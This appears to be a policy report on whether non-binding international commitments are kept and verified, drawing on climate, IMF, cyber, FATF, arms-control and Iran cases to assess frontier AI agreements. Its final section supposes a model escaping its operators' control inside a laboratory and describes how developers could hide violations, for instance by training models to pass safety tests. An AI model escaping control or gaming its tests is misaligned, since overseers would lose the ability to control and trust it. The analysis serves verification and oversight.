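Pledge and review has some attractions for frontier AI. It got the United States and China to set climate targets at the same time, which Kyoto never did. Barrett and Dannenberg note that the temptation to free-ride generally increases with the size of the group, and only a few countries build frontier models. The AI summit declarations contain no reporting duties, so even a weak review would add something.

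However, outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use, its power stations and satellite measurements. UNEP calculated that American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, in a report the US government refused to endorse. The margin of error for global emissions is about 9%. But a satellite image of a data centre cannot show which model the computers are training, what that model can do or whether the developer has kept a promise to hold it back. Unlike the students in Magdeburg, who could see every chip, reviewers would have to rely heavily on what governments and companies chose to disclose.

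Disclosure about AI would also face the transparency-security trade-off. The United States obtained exemptions at Kyoto for some military fuel use abroad, even though emissions data reveal little about how to defeat a country's armed forces.

Governments also have more time to respond to a broken climate pledge than to a broken AI pledge. Five years of emissions at the current rate raise peak warming by about 0.1°C, according to UNEP. That is harmful, but countries can still set tougher targets in the next round. Developers release new frontier models every few months, so a government that secretly broke an AI pledge might be well ahead before the first review, and might also have built a dangerous system.

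Such a lead might not last, but a government that expects it to last has little reason to wait for a review. Cooperative players in the experiment gave less once they saw others giving little, but governments that fear falling behind in AI might never start cooperating. The Paris Agreement's five-year cycle would be far too slow for them, and a faster one would require them to hand over sensitive information more often.

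## Do states keep promises that do not bind them?

A country that sets its own climate target can choose one it would have met anyway. Governments have similar freedom with most international commitments because they decide which to accept, so a good record of compliance may mean only that they promised very little. Political scientists call this the selection problem. They have studied it mostly in treaties, but it also affects any claim that non-binding promises work.

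### Good behaviour or easy promises?

The lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that almost all nations keep almost all their obligations almost all of the time. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, say people often repeat this remark, though nobody seems to have offered evidence for it. They doubt that anyone could, since it is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

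Chayes and Chayes nevertheless think it is reasonable to assume that governments tend to comply. Officials have limited time, so they don't keep reassessing whether every agreement is worth following. Once a ministry has adopted a rule, its staff normally follow it, and anyone who wants to break it openly has to persuade the others. Governments also help write the treaties they join, and may change their view of their own interests during the negotiations. When a state does fall short, Chayes and Chayes think it often has not deliberately chosen to cheat.

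Much of this could apply to non-binding agreements too. A regulator that has built its procedures around a memorandum with a foreign agency will probably keep using them, whether or not the memorandum has legal force. But habit is a weaker safeguard when a state would gain a lot by breaking its promise.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with regulatory treaties and that few treaties punish violators, but they dispute that punishment is therefore unnecessary. They compare treaties to the music a school orchestra chooses. If the orchestra rehearses less and makes no more mistakes than before, that doesn't prove rehearsals are pointless, because the players may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise avoid negotiating agreements that they expect members to keep breaking.

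Downs and colleagues focus on the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. In their example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without a deal. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more if it cheats while the other complies. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. The countries can deter cheating by threatening to suspend cooperation for a time. A 5% cut requires the threat of a two-period suspension, while a cut of about 37% requires the threat of a permanent one, and no threat of this kind can sustain a deeper cut.

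Those figures depend on the payoffs Downs and colleagues assumed, but they also found real agreements that were shallow. The SALT II arms treaty reduced the number of launchers but allowed American and Soviet nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. Countries made most of their early cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals before the Montreal Protocol was ratified. Trade commitments did become deeper, and governments also made it easier to retaliate against violators when they created the World Trade Organization.

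Downs and colleagues also describe deliberate cheating under the naval treaties between the world wars. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% bigger than announced, and the United States missed most Japanese violations. Foreign observers could see that a country was building a ship but could not easily tell its exact size.

The INF Treaty and START are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, because both made real cuts without providing for punishment. They reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. That is a fair point about START, but if every deep cut can count as evidence that governments no longer wanted the weapons, it is hard to imagine a case that would prove the theory wrong.

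### A promise to the IMF

To find out whether a promise changes a country's behaviour, researchers have to estimate what the country would have done without it. They have argued about this for years, using the case of Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's Articles of Agreement. A country that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments to foreigners for current transactions, such as imports and interest. If an importer owes money abroad, for example, the authorities should let it obtain the foreign currency to pay.

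An IMF member can put off accepting Article VIII indefinitely, but once it accepts, the obligation is legally binding and permanent. Because the IMF rarely punishes violations, the case shows what a promise can do with little enforcement. It is not direct evidence of what a non-binding promise does, since the obligation is legally binding.

In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) compared countries that had accepted Article VIII with countries that had not, using records from 133 countries that covered an average of about 20 years each. She adjusted for economic growth, trade shocks, the balance of payments and other conditions. In her main comparison, a country that had not accepted the commitment had an 87% chance of imposing restrictions, while an otherwise similar country that had accepted it had a 69% chance. The difference was largest, at about 27 percentage points,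 two years after a country had last imposed restrictions, and had almost disappeared by the sixth year.

Simmons argues that governments comply to protect their reputations with investors. Countries with a stronger domestic rule of law were much more likely to keep the commitment, and countries were more likely to break it when their neighbours did. IMF borrowers were more likely than other members to impose restrictions, which suggests that the Fund was not using its loans to enforce the rule.

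But countries that accepted Article VIII might have differed from the others in ways that Simmons had not measured. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data, from 1967 to 1997, to examine what countries did before they signed. The share imposing restrictions began to fall sharply about four years before signing, from 70% to 31%. This was partly because the IMF usually encouraged members to remove their restrictions before making the commitment.

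A government that has come to believe in open markets may both remove restrictions and accept Article VIII. A simple comparison would then credit the commitment with the effects of the belief. Von Stein's model deals with this by estimating the decision to sign together with the decision to restrict payments. In simplified form:

Tendency to sign = wγ + μ

Tendency to restrict payments = xβ + ε

The variables w and x are things researchers can measure, such as economic growth, and γ and β are their effects. μ and ε are everything unmeasured, including political will. An ordinary comparison gives the right answer if μ and ε are unrelated. But if governments with a high μ tend to have a low ε, the countries that sign are also the ones least likely to restrict payments even without signing, and the comparison exaggerates the effect of signing. For countries that had signed, von Stein estimated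 the correlation between μ and ε at −0.53, which is fairly strong.

After she allowed for this, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without them, and had almost no effect after that. She concluded that Article VIII worked mainly as a screen, which allowed investors to identify the governments already committed to open payments, because others would have found it too difficult to qualify.

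### Why did the answers differ?

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that governments that intend to comply are more likely to sign a treaty, but signing may also lead them to try harder to comply when circumstances change. Some governments may have removed restrictions early because they were preparing to sign, in which case the treaty deserves part of the credit for that too.

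Simmons and Hopkins also found that selection explained less of the disagreement than von Stein thought. When they ran her model assuming no unmeasured selection, the estimated effect rose only from about 10 to 14 points for countries that had just had restrictions, and from 13 to 16 points a year later. The way each study handled time mattered more. Simmons used smooth curves for how the risk of new restrictions changed over the years, whereas von Stein used separate markers for the first two years. With von Stein's markers, Simmons's original model gave an effect of 12.4 points a year after the last restriction, almost the same as the selection model's 12.9.

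They also had a technical objection to one variable in von Stein's equation for signing. It took the value 1 only in the years after a country had signed, so it perfectly predicted that those countries were signatories. Statistical models of this type cannot produce reliable estimates from such a variable.

Simmons and Hopkins instead looked for pairs of countries that had been alike before one of them signed. They found good matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 new signatories. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, but the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 3.9 to 43.1 points. They also concede that matching only partly solves the original problem, because two countries can match on every measure and still have governments with different intentions. They tried to reduce this risk by matching on signs of political will,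 such as openness to foreign capital.

Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, tried to account for unmeasured factors, as von Stein had, while making weaker assumptions about their statistical distribution. They found that accepting Article VIII reduced the chance of restrictions by 5.9 percentage points among countries that accepted it, and that the effect lasted about a decade. They estimated that acceptance would have reduced the chance by 10.5 points among countries that had not accepted it. They take the gap as evidence of screening, since the countries that accepted had less to change.

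| Study | How it dealt with selection | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Adjusted for measured conditions | 18 points in the main comparison, 27 at the peak |
| Von Stein | Modelled unmeasured factors | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matched similar countries | 24 points in the year after signing |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | Modelled unmeasured factors more flexibly | 6 points for signatories, lasting about ten years |

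Braumoeller and colleagues tried 153 combinations of assumptions and chose the model that best fitted the data, so their answer is probably not final. But all four studies found that the commitment had some effect, at least for a while. The effect was probably smaller than the simple comparison suggested.

Non-binding promises might be worse at both constraining governments and screening them. Simmons and Hopkins argue that a treaty puts more of a government's reputation at stake than a policy announcement does, because states accept a general principle that treaties must be kept. The IMF could screen countries because it discouraged them from accepting Article VIII until they were ready. When any government can endorse a summit declaration the same day, other states learn much less about which ones intend to keep it.

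### The pledge on commercial hacking

Governments made two voluntary commitments about cyber operations in 2015. In July, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave online. Under one of them, states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure. On 23 December the UN General Assembly called on all its members to be guided by the experts' report.

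That same day, hackers cut off electricity to roughly 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over attacks on the Ukrainian grid, including this one. Russia has denied involvement. The attack shows how little the norms could restrain a state willing to break them and deny it, though one attack does not show that they had no influence on anyone.

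The other commitment was narrower. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. They did not ban ordinary spying. They agreed to set up regular ministerial talks on cybercrime and a hotline for problems that arose, but no inspections or penalties.

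In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published figures that seemed to show success. It had examined 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. The number of networks these groups were actively exploiting fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by the spring of 2016.

However, FireEye found that the decline had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in May 2014. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which may have given officers less opportunity to hack for private clients. In the weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, American officials signalled that they were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had benefited from stolen secrets.

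As with Article VIII, behaviour changed before the promise. China could have been preparing for an agreement, as Simmons and Hopkins suggest some IMF members did, but that seems unlikely in mid-2014, when no such deal was in sight. The threat of sanctions better explains why China made the pledge when it did. The pledge may still have helped afterwards by giving both governments an agreed description of what was forbidden.

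FireEye's figures are also limited because the company could count only the break-ins it found, and Chinese hackers may have become fewer, more skilled and harder to detect. Another American security company, CrowdStrike, reported that intrusions into technology and drug companies continued in the first weeks after the pledge.

American officials later said that China had broken its promise. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said Chinese activity was well beyond what the two countries had agreed. The next month, the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with a long campaign against technology companies and their customers, and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Britain accused China of breaking a similar promise. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of fabricating the charges.

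The wording of the pledge makes such disputes difficult to settle. Stealing an aircraft engine design to help a manufacturer breaks the pledge, but stealing it to help an air force perhaps does not. Investigators can sometimes trace the hackers, but they would also need to know who received the files and why. Even before 2015, China had denied stealing secrets for its companies, so the government could promise not to do it without admitting anything or announcing a change of policy.

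### When banks do the punishing

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has achieved much more with non-binding rules. The G7 governments founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later began fighting terrorist financing too. Its forty recommendations cover matters such as how banks identify customers and what they must report to the authorities. The recommendations are not a treaty, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them.

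FATF and its regional partners check what governments do. Assessors from other countries study a government's laws, visit to question officials and banks, and publish a report with grades. If a government does not fix serious weaknesses in time, FATF may put the country on its "grey list" and agree an action plan with it. For countries on its harsher "black list", which has included Iran and North Korea, FATF asks other countries to take special precautions or countermeasures.

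Banks read these lists. A payment from a listed country may require extra checks, and a bank may decide that the business is not worth the trouble. A listed country can therefore lose money even if governments do not agree on sanctions.

Researchers disagree about how much a country loses when it is put on the grey list. In *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), Collin, Cook and Soramäki used data from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages, and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments but sent as many as before. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Kida and Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing economies and estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP, a very large effect. In *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (2017), Balakina, D'Andrea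 and Masciandaro found no general effect on bank flows. The studies cover different periods and different kinds of money, which may explain part of the disagreement.

The selection problem applies here too. FATF lists countries because their controls are weak, and investors might have avoided some of them anyway. Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to choose which economic conditions to adjust for, but like matching, this helps only with measured factors.

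Listing also seems to speed up legislation. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) found that listed countries adopted laws on terrorist financing that met FATF's standard faster. Pakistan, for example, was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022 and completed 34 items on its action plans before FATF removed it. But new laws are easier to count than honest investigations, so faster legislation does not necessarily mean less money for terrorists.

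The pressure works less well on a country whose banks everyone needs. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies. A law enacted in January 2021 required companies to report their owners to the Treasury. The requirement took effect in January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. FATF has never put the United States on its grey list. A similar scheme for AI might get smaller countries to comply while leaving the two that matter most fairly free to ignore it.

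### Do voters punish broken promises?

Citizens could punish their own leaders even when foreign governments and banks do not. Tomz (2007) tested this in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* by describing an invasion to more than 1,000 American adults. Some read that the president stayed out of the conflict, and others that he threatened to push back the invaders and then did nothing. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher in the second group, although the outcome for the invaded country was the same and the president had broken no law.

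So breaking a commitment can hurt a leader politically even if the commitment is not legally binding. But leaders can reduce the damage. In a later experiment, *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Levendusky and Horowitz found that Americans were more forgiving when the president said that new information had changed his mind. A president who abandoned a promise about AI could usually cite new information too.

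People also care about the policy that was promised. In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2014) asked Americans about breaking a trade agreement and found that the agreement mattered most to people without strong opinions on trade. Those who already favoured or opposed trade barriers mainly judged the policy itself. If this holds more widely, a president whose supporters dislike a commitment has little to fear from breaking it.

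Tingley and Tomz studied the Paris Agreement in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements* (2022), using national samples of Americans. Criticism from foreign countries increased support for complying with the agreement. The effect was largest when the United States had partly complied, and smaller when it had complied fully or not at all. The government could weaken the effect by defending its record. Democrats responded more than Republicans, so shaming may have less influence on the voters a Republican president depends on.

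These experiments do not settle whether a government would face worse consequences for breaking a promise if the promise were binding. The closest test is an earlier study, Tingley and Tomz's *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), which found that people were more willing to shame or sanction a country for polluting if it was also violating a treaty. But the study compared a treaty with no treaty, so it cannot separate the effect of legal force from the effect of having made a promise. A better test would describe the same promise and the same violation to everyone, and vary only whether the promise was legally binding.

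None of these experiments was about AI, and participants were told plainly what the government had done. Voters would often not know whether a laboratory had secretly trained a model beyond an agreed limit. Chinese leaders do not face competitive national elections, so even a well-informed public would have fewer ways to punish them.

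## Can a commitment be verified without being binding?

Voters, banks and foreign governments can punish a broken promise only if they find out about it. Governments sometimes let others check whether they are keeping a promise, even when it has no legal force. In 1986, 35 states made a political commitment to let foreign officers inspect their military exercises, and in 2015 Iran made one to accept much closer monitoring of its nuclear programme than any treaty required. The inspections worked for as long as the governments concerned allowed them, which was more than three decades in Europe but only about five years in Iran.

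### Military exercises in Europe

An army preparing a surprise attack can claim to be on exercise. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, states promised three weeks' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. The promise applied only up to 250 kilometres into the Soviet Union, and no state could demand an inspection.

Talks on a stronger agreement opened in Stockholm in January 1984. For the first eighteen months, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, the Soviet Union and its allies wanted a largely declaratory text, while NATO wanted specific measures. The Soviet Union dropped its opposition to inspections in late summer 1986. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, it had never before accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory.

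The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) calls its measures "politically binding", a term diplomats use for commitments without legal force. Governments later expanded the document in a series of Vienna Documents. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) gives the thresholds in the latest version, from 2011.

| | Stockholm (1986) | Vienna (2011) |
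|---|---|---|
| Exercises that need 42 days' notice | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Exercises open to foreign observers | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspections a state must accept | Up to 3 a year | Up to 3 a year |
| Visits to check data about forces | None | 1 to 15 a year, depending on size |

The Stockholm rules also restricted very large exercises. A state could hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops only if it had listed the exercise in a calendar by 15 November of the previous year. It had to give notice of exercises with more than 75,000 troops a year before that.

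A state that doubted another's compliance could name an area and request an inspection. The other state had to reply within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36 hours of the request. It could ask for reasons and dispute them, but this did not delay the visit. It could refuse only if it had already accepted three inspections that year, or one from the requesting state. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area, on the ground or from the air, with their own cameras and binoculars. Their report went to every participating state.

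The host could bar inspectors from military installations, ships, vehicles and aircraft, though it was supposed to keep restricted areas small. This eased the trade-off between transparency and security, because inspectors could estimate the size of an exercise without entering a command post.

In 1987, the first year of the new rules, governments gave notice of nearly 60 military exercises, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stockholm Accord Permits Each Side to View Maneuvers* (1987). The Soviet Union announced one near Minsk with 15,000 troops, slightly too few to require observers. American intelligence suspected it was bigger, so the United States requested an inspection, and Soviet officials agreed almost immediately. Four American officers toured the area for two days by jeep and helicopter and concluded that the announcement was accurate. The Soviet Union later inspected an exercise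 in Turkey.

A West German officer told the newspaper that NATO's observers had learned little new about Warsaw Pact forces, but he thought it more important that both sides had followed the rules without arguments. Inspections later became routine. By the time there were 56 participating states, they were conducting about 150 inspections and data-checking visits a year, according to *Meeting of the Heads of Verification Centres*, from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which grew out of the Helsinki process.

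### How Russia stopped taking part

Davis reports in *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe* that NATO governments complained for years that Russia was avoiding observers by dividing large exercises into parts with fewer than 13,000 troops each. Some of these were snap exercises. The Stockholm Document's 42-day notice rule did not apply to exercises held without warning to the troops involved, and later versions kept this exemption.

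When Russian forces gathered near Ukraine in spring 2021, Russia reportedly skipped a meeting that Ukraine had requested under the Vienna Document, but it let Swiss inspectors visit two regions near the border that May. In January 2022 it refused a Latvian inspection, reportedly citing Covid-19. Other governments could not easily prove that this was an excuse, since many states had stopped hosting inspections during the pandemic.

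On 26 January 2022, Russia said its coming exercise with Belarus was too small to require notice. Other governments then demanded explanations under the Vienna Document, but Russia missed all the resulting meetings, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations* (2026). By mid-February Russia had roughly 190,000 troops around Ukraine, and it invaded on 24 February.

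The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the Vienna Document made it easier for other governments to call out Russia's troop build-up. The document probably helped, but satellite images and American intelligence had already revealed the troops. Russia's refusal to explain itself was also an ambiguous warning.

In January 2023 Russia announced that it would not provide that year's data on its forces (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members*, 2023). Its delegate complained that the Czech Republic and Ukraine were withholding information from Russia but would receive whatever it supplied. *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (Hernández, 2023) also quotes Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu, who had said the previous August that without trust, verification becomes "a source of intelligence information". A government at war had an obvious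 reason to worry about this, though Russia had caused the mistrust by invading Ukraine.

Russia did not formally leave the Vienna Document. TASS quotes a Russian official as saying, "We do not renounce our obligations." But a state that withholds data and refuses visits can make a political commitment useless without renouncing it.

A treaty might not have constrained Russia any better. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, set legally binding limits on tanks, artillery and aircraft, with inspections. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 but kept hosting inspections under the non-binding Vienna Document for more than a decade. The United States left the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed unarmed observation flights, in 2020, and Russia left in 2021. Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control* (2026) describes both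 treaties as effectively ended and reports that the OSCE's secretary general was still proposing ways to modernise the Vienna Document.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU, accepting limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Nobody signed the text. That November the State Department told Congress that the deal was a set of political commitments, not a treaty or an executive agreement. The department thought the deal's success would depend on verification and the threat of renewed sanctions, whatever its legal form.

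Most of the limits concerned enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, fuel for most power stations is 3–5%, and the uranium in a bomb is typically about 90%.

| Subject | Limit | Planned duration | When Iran first exceeded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of enrichment | 3.67% | 15 years | July 2019 |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg | 15 years | July 2019 |
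| Machines producing enriched uranium | 5,060 first-generation centrifuges | 10 years | September 2019, with advanced centrifuges |
| Enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | None | 15 years | November 2019 |

American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb if it broke these limits. Before the deal it would have needed two or three months.

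The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, checked compliance. Its instruments measured enrichment continuously, and electronic seals showed whether anyone had tampered with stored equipment. Inspectors could visit the main enrichment plant at Natanz every day. They would also monitor the production of centrifuge parts for 20 years and of uranium concentrate for 25. A secret enrichment plant would need both, so Iran would have had to divert monitored supplies or build a second supply chain.

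The deal also had a procedure for suspicious sites that Iran had not declared. The IAEA would first ask for an explanation and, if the explanation was unsatisfactory, request access. The two sides then had 14 days to agree on how to resolve the concern. If they could not agree, a commission of the deal's eight participants had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had three more days to do it. Five votes were enough, so the United States, the three European countries and the EU could overrule Iran, Russia and China.

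Critics objected that Iran could clean up a site in 24 days. It might well have been able to hide computers or small explosives experiments, but uranium is harder to remove. In 2019 and 2020, the IAEA took samples at undeclared places where it suspected that Iran had handled nuclear material many years earlier, and found particles of processed uranium.

Iran also faced a penalty that its friends on the Security Council could not block. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, a permanent member can use its veto to protect an accused state.

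### What the inspectors found

In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps, including removing about two thirds of its centrifuges and sending most of its enriched uranium abroad. Over the next two years the agency's reports showed Iran within the main limits. But Iran twice slightly exceeded its allowance of heavy water, which some reactors use, and then shipped some out.

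President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. He objected that the deal's limits would expire and that it ignored Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region. The IAEA continued to find Iran within the enrichment limits until July 2019, when it reported that Iran had exceeded them. Iran had announced the move and presented it as a response to the lost sanctions relief. Iran enriched uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April.

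Iran ended the additional monitoring required by the 2015 nuclear deal in February 2021, and in June 2022 it had the IAEA's remaining cameras under the deal removed. The agency could no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran was making. But inspectors still visited declared nuclear facilities, and the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when Israel attacked in June 2025.

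While inspectors had full access, they showed that Iran was complying with the nuclear deal before the American withdrawal and for a year after it. Their findings didn't persuade Trump to stay, because he objected mainly to what the deal allowed.

### Three sets of obligations

Inspectors kept some access in Iran after 2021 because of a separate, binding agreement. As a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran has had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA since 1974, which requires it to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors verify what it declares. A further agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared places. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol provisionally under the 2015 deal and stopped in 2021.

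Legal force did not guarantee access either. In January 2020, while Iran was still applying the protocol, the IAEA asked to visit two undeclared sites. Iran did not agree until August, well past the 24 days the deal allowed. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, although its safeguards agreement was still in force.

The third text was Security Council Resolution 2231 of July 2015, which endorsed the deal. Its sanctions provisions bound all UN members. But it only "calls upon" states to support the deal's implementation, and most lawyers do not think this turned every promise in the deal into a legal duty. In August 2020 the United States tried to use the resolution to restore UN sanctions, but almost all the other Council members said it had given up that right when it left the deal. Britain, France and Germany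 used the same procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, though Russia and China dispute their validity.

The 2015 nuclear deal was a political commitment, so Iran could not sue the United States for breaking it. Iran instead went to the International Court of Justice under a 1955 friendship treaty. In October 2018 the Court ordered the United States to make sure its sanctions did not block medicine, food and parts for civilian aircraft. The United States announced the same day that it would end the friendship treaty. A binding nuclear deal would have given Iran a broader claim, but a president determined to leave could probably have withdrawn from that too.

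### The Moscow Treaty

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 was legally binding, unlike the Stockholm Document and the Iran deal. It required the United States and Russia each to have no more than 1,700–2,200 strategic nuclear warheads by 31 December 2012. The US Senate approved it 95 to 0.

The treaty was only about 500 words long. It did not define which warheads counted or require either country to destroy any. It would expire on the day the limit took effect, and either party could leave on three months' notice.

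The Moscow Treaty had no inspectors of its own, so the United States and Russia relied on those of the older START treaty. START assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, and inspectors could check that a missile carried no more than that. These inspections were useful but did not give a full count of deployed warheads. START expired in December 2009, and New START did not take effect until February 2011, so for fourteen months neither country could inspect the other's missiles. New START then replaced the Moscow Treaty, whose warhead limit had not yet taken effect.

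The United States had reduced its deployed warheads to the level the treaty required by 2009, but this is weak evidence that legal force mattered. Bush had announced the same range as American policy in November 2001, before the United States and Russia agreed on a treaty. The legal form Putin had insisted on gave Russia a commitment that later American presidents would inherit, but did not help it check whether they were keeping that commitment.

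### The law in the background

The Stockholm Document and the Iran deal both had binding agreements around them, so they may not show that political commitments alone can support inspections. This objection is weak for Stockholm. Inspectors did receive diplomatic immunity on the terms of an existing treaty, but when the Americans visited Minsk in 1987, no treaty in force limited conventional forces across Europe or opened them to inspection. The treaty that did so came in 1990. Lachowski (2004), in *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe*, attributes it mainly to political change in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, but says the earlier measures may have helped.

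The objection is much stronger for Iran. The IAEA already had trained inspectors in the country because of the safeguards agreement, and binding UN sanctions had given Iran a reason to negotiate. But in 2006 the Security Council had also legally required Iran to stop enriching uranium, and Iran had refused. It accepted strict limits only in a political deal that offered it something in return.

No international body inspects frontier AI, so a political agreement would have to create its verification system almost from scratch, as the Stockholm agreement did.

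## What could be verified about frontier AI commitments?

The evidence that inspectors of frontier AI would need depends on what governments had promised. The table covers four commitments that governments have made or discussed, some only loosely. In the table, a model's "weights" are the numbers it learned in training.

| Commitment | Evidence of compliance | Who holds it | What a violator could hide | What else inspectors might learn |
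|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Security logs, internal investigations, victims' accounts | Developers, cloud companies, victims | Incidents that nobody outside noticed | Weaknesses in software and networks |
| Test models before release | Test results, and proof that the tested model is the released one | Developers and testers | A stronger version, or early use inside the company | The model's dangerous abilities, perhaps its weights |
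| Keep humans in military decisions | Weapon software, operating rules, records of approvals | Armed forces | A setting that removes the human | Tactics, targets and weapon performance |
| Limit training compute | Chip counts, records of each job, power and network readings | Data-centre operators and chip makers | Undeclared chips, or training disguised as other work | Models, code and customers' data |

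*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how soon dozens of methods could be ready. Both reports assume a state might spend heavily on cheating. The 2025 report is a working paper that had not been peer reviewed when it came out.

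According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must check that the work a state declares follows the rules and that the state isn't doing undeclared work. The second check is usually harder, since a state can open its records to show what it did but cannot easily show that it did nothing else.

### Reporting serious incidents

Without a public definition of an incident, neither the United States nor China could call a missing report on their planned channel a violation. Even with a definition, the lack of a report could mean either that no incident had occurred or that a government had not reported one.

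An AI system that attacks a company abroad leaves evidence on the victim's network. But if a model escapes its operators' control inside a laboratory and the staff shut it down, all the evidence may be on the laboratory's own servers. Incidents of this second kind are therefore the easiest to conceal, and the ones foreigners would most need to be told about.

Scher and Thiergart suggest shared, anonymous reporting channels, which they think could build trust without revealing highly sensitive information. Anonymity helps a company that fears embarrassment, but it helps less with reports of software flaws, because a warning detailed enough to let others fix a flaw may also let them exploit it.

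Inspectors looking for unreported incidents would depend mostly on what staff tell them. Baker and colleagues propose that staff meet inspectors regularly and in private, and that inspectors ask only about agreed subjects, so that employees do not reveal unrelated secrets. Hiding something that a whole laboratory knew about would require many people to stay silent. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a handful of security staff might handle an incident, and laboratories may need fewer people as AI does more of the work. A Chinese engineer who reported a violation to American inspectors would take an enormous risk, as might an American on a classified project. Scher and Thiergart propose offering whistleblowers asylum.

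### Testing models before release

Bessent has proposed that the United States and China exchange methods for testing advanced models. If they went further and promised to test every frontier model for dangerous abilities before its release, inspectors would need to confirm that the developer had tested the same model it released, that nobody had tampered with the results, and that the tests measured those abilities.

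Computers can already check whether a released model is the same one that was tested. A program turns each model's files into a short code called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the files, so matching hashes show that the models are identical. To stop the developer from faking the hash, the test could run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only agreed code and hides the data even from the machine's owner. The developer would not have to hand over its weights, and the testers would not have to reveal their questions, which the developer could otherwise train the model to answer safely.

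Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a limited version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, according to Baker and colleagues. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 chip worked on only one chip at a time, while large models run on several. They also doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a government that possessed them.

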